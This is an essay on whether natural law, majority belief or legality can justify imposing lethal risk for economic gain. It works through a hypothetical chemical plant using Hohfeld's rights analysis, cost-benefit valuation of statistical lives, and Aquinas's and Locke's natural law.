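# Can natural law, majority belief or legality give anyone the moral right to risk other people's lives for economic gain?

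## What it means to claim a right to risk other people's lives

Risk imposition is any act that raises another person's chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Driving through a town and storing ammonia beside a school are both examples. Hardly anyone thinks such acts are all wrong or all acceptable. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, the philosopher David McCarthy (1997) starts from the view that people may impose some risks only with the other person's consent and others without asking. The hard cases are activities that earn money for their operators and put everyone nearby at some risk of death. When someone challenges such an activity, its operator often claims a right to continue and defends that claim by appealing to a moral law binding on everyone, to what most people think, or to what the law allows.

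A hypothetical chemical plant emits fumes that give each of 100,000 residents an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of death each year. The plant therefore causes an average of one death a year, known as one expected death. If each resident's risk is independent of the others', the plant causes no deaths in about 37% of years and two or more in roughly a quarter of years. A filter would remove the risk completely and cost $15 million a year. The residents ask for the filter, but the owner refuses, claiming a right to run the plant without it.

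### What the owner might mean

Most of the trouble with that sentence comes from the word "right". In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1913) complained that lawyers used the word for several different relations between people, and that their arguments went wrong as a result. Three of those relations matter for the plant.

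- A liberty (Hohfeld preferred "privilege") is the absence of a duty. The owner has a liberty to run without the filter if the owner has no duty to the residents not to. Running the plant then wrongs none of them.
- A claim-right is something that other people owe to the holder. If the owner has a claim-right to run unfiltered, the residents and the town council have a duty to the owner not to get in the way.
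- A power is an ability to change what people may do to one another, as consent does. An owner who means this is claiming the authority to settle the matter, so that the decision to skip the filter is what makes skipping it permissible.

Hohfeld used the example of a shrimp salad to show that a person can be at liberty to do something without others having a duty not to interfere. Suppose the salad's owners tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but don't promise to stay out of his way. He wrongs nobody by eating it, and the owners don't wrong him if they hold on to the dish. Similarly, even if the plant's owner breaks no duty by running it without a filter, it doesn't follow that the town would wrong the owner by passing an ordinance that requires one. Hohfeld criticized an English judge, Lord Lindley, for starting with a person's liberty to trade, calling it a "right", and concluding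 that everyone else had a duty not to interfere. Whether others should have that duty needs a separate argument.

A claim-right can also exist without a liberty. Some philosophers think people have a right to do wrong, meaning that others may not force them to do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) gives the example of a rowdy antiwar demonstration near a Remembrance Day service. An owner could likewise say, "Perhaps I ought to fit the filter, but nobody may make me." This position is coherent, but it concedes the residents' moral point that the owner ought to fit the filter.

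The owner first needs the liberty to run unfiltered. As Hohfeld pointed out, one party has a liberty exactly to the extent that the other party has no claim. To assert this liberty is therefore to deny that any resident has a claim against running unfiltered. This must be true of each of the 100,000 residents, because liberties hold between particular people. A man who has promised one friend never to eat shrimp salad has lost his liberty towards that friend but kept it towards everyone else. Similarly, a deal with one resident doesn't give the owner a liberty towards the neighbour.

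Another of Hohfeld's examples, taken from a judge named Cave, applies to a lot of loose talk about the freedom to do business. Lawyers arguing a case before the House of Lords had said that a man has "a perfect right to fire off a gun". Cave thought they meant that he is free to fire it so long as he infringes nobody's rights. The owner of the plant is free to make chemicals in the same sense, but that freedom doesn't settle the residents' question, which is whether the fumes infringe anybody's rights.

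Hohfeld wrote about legal rights, but philosophers now apply his scheme to moral rights too. Legal rights come from the laws of a society, while a moral right holds whether or not any law recognises it. The two can differ even in everyday situations. A shopper who edges a full cart into the checkout line just ahead of a tired parent carrying triplets has a legal liberty to do it but, on the view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out, a moral duty not to. Similarly, if the plant has a valid permit and no statute requires a filter, the owner has a legal liberty to run without one. Residents who know this and still object are denying that the owner has a moral liberty to do so.

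### Whose risk it is

Suppose the owner lives next to the chimney, breathes the same fumes as the residents, and asks why they can't accept the risk too. The owner is accepting a risk to the owner's own life but imposing one on the residents. The probability of harm is the same for each person, so it doesn't reflect this difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk, a reasonably complete ethics of risk has to distinguish risks people take themselves, risks others impose on them with their acceptance, and risks others impose on them without it.

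A person may also claim to act as somebody's agent. In Hohfeld's analysis, appointing an agent grants that agent certain powers, so an agent who exceeds them acts without authority. Parents are different because no child appoints them, and the law tends to limit what they may accept on a child's behalf. *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944) concerned a Jehovah's Witness and a child in her care. Justice Rutledge wrote for the US Supreme Court that adults may make martyrs of themselves but have no similar right to make martyrs of their children, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

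American rules on medical research set more specific limits. Under HHS's *Subpart D*, the federal health department's regulations on research with children, a parent's permission counts only for certain categories of study, even if the parent finds other risks acceptable. One category covers research with no more than minimal risk. Another allows more than minimal risk where the procedure offers a prospect of direct benefit to the individual child.

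The plant's owner is imposing risk on strangers, not acting as their agent or trustee. No resident appointed the owner, and a trustee would have to show that the risk served the people in the trustee's care, whereas here the plant keeps the $15 million a year. A town council that approved the plant would have a better case for acting on the residents' behalf, though how much its approval can justify is a question about consent and voting.

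In *Risk and Rights* (2012), the philosopher Klaus Steigleder defends two principles together: everyone has a right not to be exposed to risks of relevant harm without sufficient reason, and everyone has a right, within limits, to act in ways that put others at risk. Anyone who drives to work relies on the second. The owner could rely on it too, but would have to show that imposing a 1 in 100,000 annual risk of death on 100,000 people to save the cost of a filter falls within the limits.

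### Infringing a right and violating it

Even if the residents have a claim against the fumes, it doesn't follow that the plant must stop. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977), distinguishes infringing a right from violating it, which people usually treat as the same thing. Someone infringes a right by bringing about something that the right-holder had a right not to have happen, and violates it if doing so is also wrong.

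Thomson imagines a child who will die without a drug. The only supply within reach is yours, locked in a box on your back porch, and you are out of town and can't be reached. If we break open the box and give the child the drug, we infringe your property rights, but Thomson thinks we do nothing wrong, so we don't violate them. She argues that you had those rights all along because we have to offer to pay for at least part of the damage, and we wouldn't owe you anything if you had no right that we leave the box alone.

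Other philosophers say that nobody infringed your right over the drug, because that right always had a built-in exception for dying children. Thomson's question about payment is a good reply to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports another objection, that nobody could ever list all the exceptions to even the simplest right. If rights had such exceptions built in, people would have to work out who ought to win a dispute before they could know what rights anyone had, so rights couldn't help settle it.

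The distinction gives the owner a fallback. If the owner can't defend "you have no claim against the fumes", they can argue "you have a claim, but I am justified in overriding it". On either view, running the plant is permissible. McCarthy notes that two people can agree completely about which acts are permissible and still disagree about which rights people have, because they explain the permissions differently. The difference matters in practice because, on the second view, the owner probably owes the residents compensation.

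The fallback is harder to defend than the drug box example suggests. Thomson's rescuers break into a box to save a life, whereas the plant owner risks lives only to save the cost of a filter. Thomson herself thinks the right not to be killed is far more stringent than a right over a box, and that the child's need would not have justified killing the box's owner to get the drug. The plant owner would have a stronger case if the plant made something that saved lives elsewhere, such as chlorine for a region's drinking water, and couldn't run with the filter in place.

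### Named victims and statistical ones

Nobody knows which resident the plant will kill this year. Economists and regulators call such a death the loss of a "statistical life". The value of a statistical life is the sum a group would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. In *The Rights of Statistical People*, the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling (2000) distinguishes two meanings of the term. A statistical life can be a real life that somebody will lose, though we can't tell whose, or it can be only many small risks added together and not a life at all.

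She argues that neither idea justifies giving statistical people weaker protection. She points out that we don't let one person shoot another because the death is worth $10 million to the shooter, yet it has become common to argue that a firm may go on doing lethal harm if stopping would cost more than the lives are "worth". The analysts also contradict their own claim that only risks are at stake, not lives, when they adjust their figures for the number of life-years saved, because that adjustment makes sense only if somebody is going to lose those years.

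The shooter wants the victim dead, while the plant's owner would be glad if nobody died, so the shooting comparison changes the intention as well as whether anyone knows the victim's name. A better test is to suppose that a blood test shows the plant's fumes are harmless to everyone in town except one woman, Ana, whom they will certainly kill this year. The expected number of deaths is still one, and the owner's intentions haven't changed. Very few people would now accept "I have the right to run without it". But Ana's own risk has also gone from 1 in 100,000 to certainty, and people may be objecting to this concentration of the danger on one person. Philosophers disagree about whether being identified matters in itself.

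Whether the victims can be identified matters for compensation. Thomson's rescuers know whose box they broke, but if the fumes cause a common cancer, perhaps nobody will ever find out which of the town's cancer deaths came from the plant. An owner who admits to a justified infringement may not know which family to pay, and would have to pay all the residents for bearing the risk or compensate every family that loses someone to that cancer.

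### What a fact can do in an argument

Asked to defend the moral liberty, the owner will probably reach for one of three things.

Natural law is moral law said to apply to all human beings and to be knowable by reason, regardless of custom or statute. John Locke argued that people had rights to "life, liberty, and estate" before any government existed. An owner might appeal to natural law to argue that the freedom to make a living from one's own property does not come from a legislature.

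An appeal to majority belief rests on what most people think about the risk. The owner might cite a survey or point out that people calmly accept similar dangers from traffic.

An appeal to legality rests on positive law, the law that people make through statutes and court rulings. To make this appeal, the owner shows the permit and points out that no rule requires the filter.

Judging such an appeal requires knowing what role the fact plays in the argument. Hohfeld distinguished operative facts, which change a legal relation, from evidential facts, which only help to show that some other fact holds. A signed contract can be both at different times. Handing it over in January helps to create the obligation, but in court later that year it serves only as evidence of what happened in January. For moral arguments about risk, it helps to divide operative facts further, which gives four roles.

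A fact can be a ground for a moral claim, which means it makes the claim true. If "most people accept this risk" is a ground, then their accepting the risk makes it acceptable, and they can't be mistaken about it. A fact can also be evidence, which makes the claim more likely to be true without making it true, as a thermometer reading indicates a fever but doesn't cause one. If most people who have studied the plant's emissions think the risk acceptable, that might be a reason to suspect that it is. A fact can be an authorisation, an act that makes permissible what wasn't permissible before, such as a valid vote by the residents to let the plant run unfiltered for five years. Or it can be a specification, which fixes a detail that moral principle leaves open. Morality requires drivers not to endanger pedestrians, but a traffic law has to set the speed limit at, for example, 50 kilometres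 an hour.

We can test which role a fact has by imagining that it changes. Suppose a new poll shows that the majority has turned against the plant. If majority belief was the ground, running the plant unfiltered was fine yesterday and is wrong today. If it was evidence, nothing about the plant has changed, but we should be less confident that running it unfiltered is permissible. Withdrawing an authorisation normally ends the permission from then on, without making earlier emissions wrong. If a legislature changes a specification, the number changes but the underlying duty remains the same.

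Arguments for risky business often go wrong by treating evidence that a risk is acceptable as permission to impose it. Suppose a survey finds that 70% of residents think the plant's risk is acceptable. The owner can reasonably cite this as evidence, but then goes on to claim that "the community has agreed". Answering a survey doesn't give the owner permission. A resident can think a risk acceptable in general and still refuse to bear it for this owner's benefit, and the other 30% didn't even say it was acceptable.

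An owner can make a similar mistake with the permit. Suppose the regulator has set a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year on the risk to any one resident's life, and the plant is exactly at that limit. The limit specifies how much risk is too much, assuming that plants like this may impose some risk on their neighbours for profit. If the owner then cites the limit as proof that the residents have no claim, the argument is circular and doesn't answer the residents, because they dispute that very assumption.

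## Working out the trade between lives and money

An owner who can't justify the risk by pointing to the permit might try to show that the regulator's limit is sensible. The usual method is cost-benefit analysis, which puts a dollar value on the death that the filter would prevent and compares it with the filter's cost. Governments routinely do this, so the owner can claim that the practice is normal.

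### Putting a price on a small risk

Analysts use a dollar figure called the value of a statistical life. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) web page, explains the idea with numbers that happen to match the plant's. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay an average of $100 to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. EPA stresses that this is not the price of saving a particular person from certain death. The figure therefore can't be used for Ana, whom the fumes were sure to kill in the blood-test example, since she might refuse any sum.

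Most of the evidence comes from wages. Economists compare jobs that differ in danger and try to control for other differences, such as education and experience. If workers who face an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year earn $1,400 more than similar workers in safer jobs, then 10,000 of them together receive an extra $14 million for one extra expected death. Other economists apply the same reasoning to the prices of products such as smoke detectors and safety options on cars, or ask people in surveys what they would pay to reduce their risk of death.

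All of these methods have known weaknesses. Wages show the price workers put on danger only if they know how dangerous their jobs are and could have taken safer ones. A roofer with no other offer may take the risk for almost no extra pay. Survey respondents don't have to pay anything, and few of them have much feel for the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 2 in 100,000. The studies behind EPA's figure are also old. Cropper, Joiner and Krupnick (2023), in *Revisiting EPA's VSL*, trace it to 17 wage studies and five surveys from 1974 to 1991, and think newer research is good enough to replace them. EPA (2024) acknowledges in its guidelines for economists that the data are old and may reflect preferences people no longer hold.

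Even a perfect wage study would only show how much extra pay workers accepted for taking a risk, and the people living near the plant haven't agreed to anything.

### The official figures, and the plant's sum

The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The federal health department's central estimate is $14.1 million (Kearsley, 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). EPA still recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or about $12 million today after adjusting only for inflation. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gives agencies a range whose upper end is about $16 million in 2023 dollars.

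At $14 million a life, removing the plant's risk is worth $14 million a year, or $140 to each resident. The filter costs $15 million, or $150 per resident, so it fails the test at that value but passes at $16 million a life. Both values are within the range federal agencies treat as reasonable.

| Assumption | Worth of the filter per resident | Result at a cost of $150 |
|---|---|---|
| $12 million a life | $120 | Fails |
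| $14 million a life | $140 | Fails |
| $16 million a life | $160 | Passes |
| $14 million for adults, double for children, who are a fifth of the town | $168 | Passes |

The last row follows a policy that the Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted in 2024 and withdrew in February 2026. The agency had told its analysts to check their results using a value for children twice as high as for adults. In its Federal Register notice (2026), it objected that the evidence came from a handful of surveys and that a person's value would halve overnight on their 18th birthday. Those criticisms are fair, but using one value for everyone is also a choice. With children at double value, the filter would pass in any town where they make up more than about 7% of the population. EPA has said there is enough evidence that people pay more to avoid dying of cancer than in an accident. If the fumes cause cancer,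 a premium of 8% would also be enough for the filter to pass.

EPA itself made a bigger change in January 2026, when it announced in its analysis of a rule on gas turbines (EPA 2026) that it would stop putting dollar values on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It said its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision", and that it would go on counting tons of emissions until it trusted its models enough to price the harm. The same analysis still puts a dollar value on operators' savings under the rule, $34 million to $87 million over eight years at a 3% discount rate.

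Resources for the Future (2026), a research institute in Washington, objected that leaving out the health benefits tilts the analysis towards weaker rules. After the *New York Times* reported the change, EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, wrote on X that the agency would still consider lives saved, but Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped From EPA Assessments* points out that the turbine document contains no analysis of health benefits. EPA is right that a single number can hide a lot of doubt, as the plant's table shows, but the normal remedy is to give a range. If an analysis includes the cost of the filter but puts no value on the deaths it would prevent, anyone comparing total costs and benefits will count those deaths as zero.

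That blank can make a large difference. In September 2026 EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for power plants, which would also have reduced ordinary air pollution. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, from November, estimates that the health benefits lost are worth more than double the savings EPA expects from the repeal.

### Compensation that nobody pays

Suppose everyone accepts $14 million. The owner gains $15 million by leaving out the filter, and the residents lose safety that they value at $14 million. The owner could give each of them $140 and still be $1 million ahead. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed judging a change by whether the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. This test, now called the Kaldor-Hicks test, doesn't require the winners to pay anyone. EPA describes its own test in the same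 way, saying that if total benefits exceed total costs, the gainers could "in principle" compensate the losers. The unfiltered plant therefore passes even if the owner keeps all $15 million.

The sum rests on the moral assumption that a gain to one person can outweigh a loss to another who gets nothing in return. Kaldor knew that the test was incomplete. In his example, the repeal of Britain's grain tariffs made bread cheaper and landlords poorer. He thought that whether the landlords should actually be compensated was a political question on which economists had no special authority. The residents are asking the owner the same kind of question.

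One defence of the test is that someone who loses from one policy will gain from the next, so nearly everyone does better over a lifetime if governments always pick the option with the larger total. That may be true of a country's regulations as a whole, but it's less convincing to people whose neighbourhood gets the polluting factory every time.

A better defence starts from the residents' own preferences. If they owned the plant together, each would have to pay $150 for a filter worth $140 to them, and on average they would rather keep the money. On this view, the law shouldn't force them to have something they wouldn't buy. That seems right for joint owners, since they would be paying more for the filter than it is worth to them. But in this case the owner would pay for the filter. Without it, each resident loses $140 worth of safety, and the owner saves $150 per resident.

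The $140 also depends on what the analyst asks. "What would you pay to be rid of the fumes?" treats clean air as something the residents have to buy, which assumes that the owner is at liberty to pollute it. If the residents have a claim against the fumes, the analyst should ask how much the owner would have to pay them to accept the risk. In surveys and experiments, people usually want more for giving something up than they would pay to get it, and here an average of $151 would reverse the result. Wage studies record what people accepted for taking a risk, but they cover only those willing to do the job, who probably mind the danger less than most people do. So the owner can't use the $140 to prove a liberty to pollute, because the analyst assumed that liberty when working out the figure.

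Analysts can adjust for who loses by giving a dollar more weight when it goes to a poorer person. OMB included such weights in its 2023 revision of Circular A-4, its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. In *Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, the economist W. Kip Viscusi called them the most problematic part of the new circular because they would shift the analysis away from measuring efficiency. OMB rescinded the revision in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The weights could have changed the plant's result if the town was poor, but they wouldn't have required the owner to pay anyone.

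EPA says that the test ignores how benefits and costs are distributed, and that it is one input among several, including ethical concerns. An owner who offers a passing result as proof of a moral right is therefore claiming more for the test than EPA does.

### The Ford Pinto memorandum

The most notorious calculation of this kind is in a 1973 memorandum by two Ford employees. They estimated that an $11 change to each vehicle would prevent 180 burn deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. They valued a death at $200,000, an injury at $67,000 and a vehicle at $700, for a total benefit of about $49.5 million. Changing 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks would have cost about $137 million.

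The magazine *Mother Jones* publicised the memorandum in 1977, in an exposé of the Pinto, a small Ford whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. In the best-known version of the story, Ford calculated that letting Pinto drivers burn and paying their families would be cheaper than fixing the car.

The legal scholar Gary Schwartz corrected this in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford had prepared the memorandum for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which was considering a new rule on fuel leaks. The calculations concerned leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and covered one year's cars and light trucks from all manufacturers. The $200,000 was the agency's estimate of what a traffic death costs society, not Ford's estimate of what it would pay in lawsuits.

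So the memorandum isn't evidence that Ford priced its own customers' deaths when it designed the Pinto, but it still shows how much such a calculation can depend on the value given to a death. The agency's $200,000 was mostly the victim's lost productivity, which leaves out nearly everything people value about being alive. With the other figures unchanged, any value above about $690,000, or roughly $5 million in today's money, would have favoured the safety change. The Department of Transportation now uses nearly three times that amount, so a regulator who repeated the calculation with a current official value would require the change.

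Many people would find the memorandum just as offensive if it used a better number, and jurors also tend to react badly to such calculations. The owner's answer to them is that everybody does this.

### Speed limits

Any country could prevent most of its road deaths by making everyone drive at walking pace. None does, because people would lose too much time. The Department of Transportation's *Economic Values Used in Analyses* lists values for travel time alongside the value of a statistical life. According to Kearsley, the health department values an hour of unpaid activity at $20.27. At that rate, its $14.1 million value for a statistical life equals about 700,000 hours, or nearly 80 years. Using those figures, an analyst would reject a lower speed limit that saved one life a year but added a million hours of travel time.

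A town still trades lives for money if it refuses to calculate the trade. A town that insists on a $15 million filter probably wouldn't insist on a $15 billion one, and wherever it sets the limit, it has decided that preventing one more death would cost too much. No town could follow a rule that every risk of death must be removed whatever the cost, so the owner's argument does support some trades between lives and money.

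The fact that speed limits trade lives for time doesn't show who may make such trades. A public authority sets the limit, voters can replace the people in charge of that authority, and the limit binds even drivers who would rather go faster. A driver who privately decided that arriving early was worth more than the danger to pedestrians, and drove through town at 120 kilometres an hour, couldn't defend it by pointing out that speed limits trade lives for time. The plant's owner is in much the same position. Most people on the road also put others at risk, bear risk from them and get somewhere in return, whereas few of the residents run chemical plants.

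It also doesn't show what the price should be. A society that accepts some deaths for faster travel hasn't chosen $14 million over $16 million. A society's tolerance of a risk is at best evidence that the risk is permissible, since many societies tolerated lead in petrol for decades.

### Safety and feasibility standards

In *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, the legal scholar Gregory Keating (2018) points to two standards for setting a limit that are stricter than cost-benefit analysis and already common in American law.

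Under a safe-level standard, regulators must reduce a risk until it is no longer significant, whatever the cost. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, for example, allows pesticide residue on food only if there is "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result". Under a feasibility standard, regulators must reduce significant risks as far as they can without endangering the activity's long-term survival. Keating's example is the Clean Air Act's rule on hazardous pollutants, which requires the greatest reduction achievable, taking cost into account.

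For the plant, both standards depend on whether the risk is significant. A yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 adds up to about 7 in 10,000 over 70 years. In a 1980 case about benzene, the lead opinion in the US Supreme Court suggested that a reasonable person might well consider a 1 in 1,000 risk of death significant, but not one in a billion. The plant's lifetime risk is close to the first figure. If it is significant, the safe-level standard requires the filter. The feasibility standard also requires it, provided that the plant can pay $15 million a year and stay in business. Neither standard depends on whether a life is valued at $14 million or $16 million.

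Keating rejects the terms of cost-benefit analysis, though he concedes that on those terms, where every good has a price, spending $150 to get $140 worth of safety is a waste. One person may sensibly trade their own safety for money, but he thinks it is a mistake to treat a society like one person when some people's lives are devastated and others profit. He also thinks that avoiding harm matters more than providing benefits, because death and disability take away abilities that people need whatever their aims, while most benefits are useful only to people with particular aims. Extraordinary hand-eye coordination, for example, is indispensable to a top tennis player but of little use to a law professor.

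The legal scholars Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, whom Keating quotes, argue that no defensible moral theory lies behind feasibility standards. The standards do have odd results. If the plant makes $60 million a year, the owner must fit the filter, but if it makes $10 million, the filter would close it, so the owner may go on exposing the residents to the same risk. Feasibility standards also trade lives against cost, since they let people die when saving them would put an industry out of business. Even a safe-level standard allows some deaths, because it leaves insignificant risks alone, and an insignificant risk will kill somebody if enough people are exposed to it.

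This reply counts against the view that the stricter standards avoid the trade altogether. It counts less against Keating, who accepts that people may impose some serious risks but disagrees about what can justify them. In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, Keating proposes replacing the comparison of costs and benefits with a judgment of "comparable value", under which only some gains are important enough to justify a significant risk of devastating injury. Saving $15 million for an owner who can easily afford the filter doesn't seem important enough. If the filter would close the plant and put 500 people out of work, the comparison is much harder, and Keating's principle doesn't supply an exchange rate between their livelihoods and a neighbour's life.

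## Testing an appeal to universal natural law

An owner may reject any weighing of money against risk to life, arguing that people have a natural right to make a living from what they own and that no regulator can make that right depend on a calculation. On this view, the right comes from natural law itself, so neither the town's opinion nor the permit matters. Testing the claim means finding out what natural law theorists thought natural law contained, and whether that includes a liberty to put neighbours at risk for money.

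### What natural law theorists claim

The best-known ancient statement of universal natural law is Cicero's, from the first century BC. In *On the Republic* he describes a law of right reason that is eternal, binds every nation, and is not "one thing at Rome, and another thing at Athens". Neither the senate nor the people can release anyone from it. Such a law would put some of the owner's rights beyond a legislature's reach, but also some of the owner's duties. If natural law forbids running the plant without a filter, no permit can release the owner from that duty.

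The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas worked out the contents of natural law in more detail in *The Natural Law*, a question in his *Summa Theologiae*. Its first precept is that people should pursue good and avoid evil. This is too general to govern a community, so Aquinas specifies it by listing the things human beings naturally seek: staying alive, having and raising children, knowing the truth and living in society. Living in society brings a duty not to offend the people one has to live with.

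Aquinas thinks the rules people derive from these principles become less reliable as they get more specific. For example, you should usually return what someone has left with you for safekeeping, but not if they want it back to harm your country. Adding conditions about how to return it only creates more ways for the rule to fail. People may also not know a rule that does hold. Aquinas cites Julius Caesar's report that some Germans once saw nothing wrong with banditry. He says bad arguments and corrupt customs can erase secondary rules like the one against banditry from people's minds, though they can't erase the first principles.

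The rule that people may earn a living from their property is much like the rule about safekeeping. The residents can accept it as a general rule and still say that it fails here. The owner's claim is far more specific, that people may earn a living from a plant that kills one neighbour a year on average, when a filter would prevent the deaths. On Aquinas's account, a conclusion that detailed gets very little certainty from the first principles.

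Aquinas also gives the owner less support than the residents. He says that some things belong to natural law because nature inclines people towards them, and his example is that one shouldn't harm another. Private property doesn't belong to it in that way. Possessions were undivided by nature, and people divided them because it was useful. Property is therefore a human addition to natural law, and it would be odd if it cancelled the duty not to harm.

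John Locke seems to support the owner better, because he thought people could acquire property without any government's help. In *The Second Treatise of Civil Government* (1690), he argues that people who gather acorns or plough unowned land come to own them through their work, at least where there is "enough, and as good" left for others. He compares this to drinking from a river, which injures nobody because others still have a whole river of the same water. The owner might make this argument about the land under the plant, but not about the air, because the residents' air is worse than before.

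Locke's law of nature also starts with a prohibition: "no one ought to harm another in his life, health, liberty, or possessions". Except to punish an offender, nobody may take away or impair another person's life or the things that help to preserve it. People also have a duty to preserve others when their own preservation isn't at stake, so the duty applies to the owner, whose preservation isn't. Locke doesn't say how small a chance of harm counts as harm, a question that Robert Nozick and later rights theorists took up.

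Locke argues that nobody can give another person more power than they have themselves. He first uses this principle against slavery, arguing that people have no arbitrary power over their own lives and so can't sell that power to a master. He then applies it to legislatures, which have only the powers people gave them and so can never have a right to destroy their subjects. A town council therefore can't give the owner the arbitrary power over the residents' lives that natural law doesn't provide.

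That limit rules out only arbitrary power, so Locke lets a government demand enormous risks when they serve to preserve everyone else. A sergeant may order a soldier up to the mouth of a cannon, where he is almost sure to die, but may not order him to hand over a single penny, because the army needs the soldier's obedience in battle to protect the country and doesn't need his money. If the region's drinking water depended on running the plant unfiltered, a council that allowed it would have a case like the army's. A council that allowed it just to save the owner $15 million a year would be more like a sergeant demanding the soldier's money, since the risk wouldn't be needed to protect anyone.

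### Slavery in Roman law

The owner could point out that every industrial country lets factories put their neighbours at some risk, and argue that reason must therefore permit it. Some Roman lawyers reasoned similarly. The jurist Gaius defined the law of nations as the law that natural reason establishes among all mankind and that all peoples follow. If he was right, a universal practice is good evidence of what natural law allows.

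Roman jurists classed slavery as contrary to nature even though it was legal and, as far as they knew, practised everywhere. In *The Institutes*, a legal textbook from the 530s, the emperor Justinian described slavery as an institution of the law of nations that makes one person the property of another, "contrary to natural right". The earlier jurist Ulpian wrote, in a passage that appears in the collection *Due Process, Equality, and Slavery in Later Roman Law*, that by natural law everyone was born free and slavery was unknown.

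They didn't conclude that anyone had to free the slaves. Ulpian was explaining where the legal procedure for freeing them came from, and Roman courts went on enforcing slavery. A thousand years later, Aquinas described servitude, like private property, as something human reason had added to natural law because it was useful.

This should worry anyone who relies on natural law, including the residents. People can believe that everyone is born free and still accept slavery if they give enough weight to its usefulness. The owner will certainly point out that the plant is useful too. But that doesn't answer the residents, because they aren't claiming the plant is useless, just as the slaves never objected to slavery on that ground.

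### Double effect, condition by condition

Unlike a slaveholder, the owner isn't doing anything to the residents on purpose. Natural law theorists apply the doctrine of double effect to harms that people cause without intending them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. Aquinas argued that one act can have two effects, only one of which the person intends. Someone who fights off an attacker may intend only to save their own life, even if the attacker dies. The act is still wrong if the defender uses more force than necessary.

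Later writers turned this into a general test with four conditions. First, the act must be good or neutral in itself. Making chemicals is neutral, so the owner meets this condition.

Second, the person must not intend the bad effect. The owner doesn't want anyone to die. Finnis, Grisez and Boyle, who developed a modern version of natural law theory, give the example of a man who takes a drug for high blood pressure, knowing that it has rare but lethal side effects. He accepts a risk of death without choosing to die. The owner can say the same about the residents' deaths, although the man risks his own life for his own health. The encyclopedia entry cites research by Joshua Knobe showing that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. This may be why some residents will insist that anyone who knowingly lets the fumes kill people must intend the deaths.

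One traditional version, from the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, adds that a person who could get the good effect without the bad one should do so. So the owner has to say what the good effect is. If it's the chemicals or the jobs, the owner should fit a filter, because the plant could still provide them. The $15 million is the only benefit the owner would lose by fitting it.

Third, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one. The owner meets this condition, because the savings come from not buying a filter and would be the same if every resident were immune to the fumes. An owner who wanted the fumes to make people ill so that they would sell their land cheaply would fail it, however small the risk.

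Fourth, there must be a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect, and the owner's whole case depends on this condition. Good intentions aren't enough. In the encyclopedia entry's example, a doctor couldn't justify treating the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine by saying that the death was only a side effect. Some philosophers, such as T. M. Scanlon, doubt that intentions alone can determine whether an act is permissible. Moschella replies that critics like Scanlon consider double effect apart from the moral theory it belongs to. On either view, the owner still needs a good enough reason.

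Writers usually take the fourth condition to mean that the benefit must be large enough to offset the harm. According to Peter Cataldo, whom the entry quotes, the Catholic tradition considers how bad the effect is, how much it depends on the act, how close it is to the act, how certain it is, and how strong the obligation to prevent it is. Most of these considerations count against the owner, since the harm is death and comes directly from the chimney. Certainty is harder to judge. Each resident's risk is only 1 in 100,000 a year, but the chance that the plant will run for ten years without killing anybody is about 1 in 22,000. Cataldo's list doesn't settle which of these numbers to use or how to weigh the considerations.

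The entry also discusses a duty to minimize foreseen harm. Writing about war, the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that people who foresee harming others must accept extra risk themselves or give up some benefit to reduce the harm. The residents are asking the owner to give up such a benefit.

Aquinas also discusses accidental killing, which fits the plant better than self-defence does. Weiss (2017), in *Aquinas's opposition to killing the innocent*, quotes him as holding that someone who does something legitimate with due care isn't guilty of a resulting death, but someone who fails to take due care is. Weiss, a scholar of religion, imagines a woman cutting down a tree. If she is in a remote forest and has looked around carefully, she isn't guilty when it falls on a hidden passer-by. If she is in a residential neighbourhood and hasn't checked, she is guilty, and she can't excuse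 herself by saying she only meant to cut down a tree. The plant's owner works among 100,000 people and knows about both the fumes and the filter.

Weiss goes further, claiming that Aquinas never allowed anyone to cause the foreseeable death of an innocent person, even unintentionally. On this reading, the self-defence passage covers only attackers, so it doesn't apply to the residents. Weiss cites the parable in which a master forbids his workers to pull up the weeds in case they uproot the wheat. Aquinas used it to argue that rulers must let the wicked live if killing them would endanger the good. If Weiss is right, no saving could be large enough to justify the deaths.

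Weiss acknowledges that few scholars read Aquinas this way. The reading is also hard to apply to small risks. The plant will almost certainly kill nobody on a given day, but it will almost certainly kill someone over ten years. Whether the owner foresees a death therefore depends on whether we count the act as running the plant for a day or for a decade. If we count it as a decade, the same rule would also require closing most busy roads.

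### Why Finnis and Grisez reject a common scale

The proportion condition seems to lead back to cost-benefit analysis, weighing $15 million against a life, but Finnis and Grisez deny that lives and money can be measured on a common scale.

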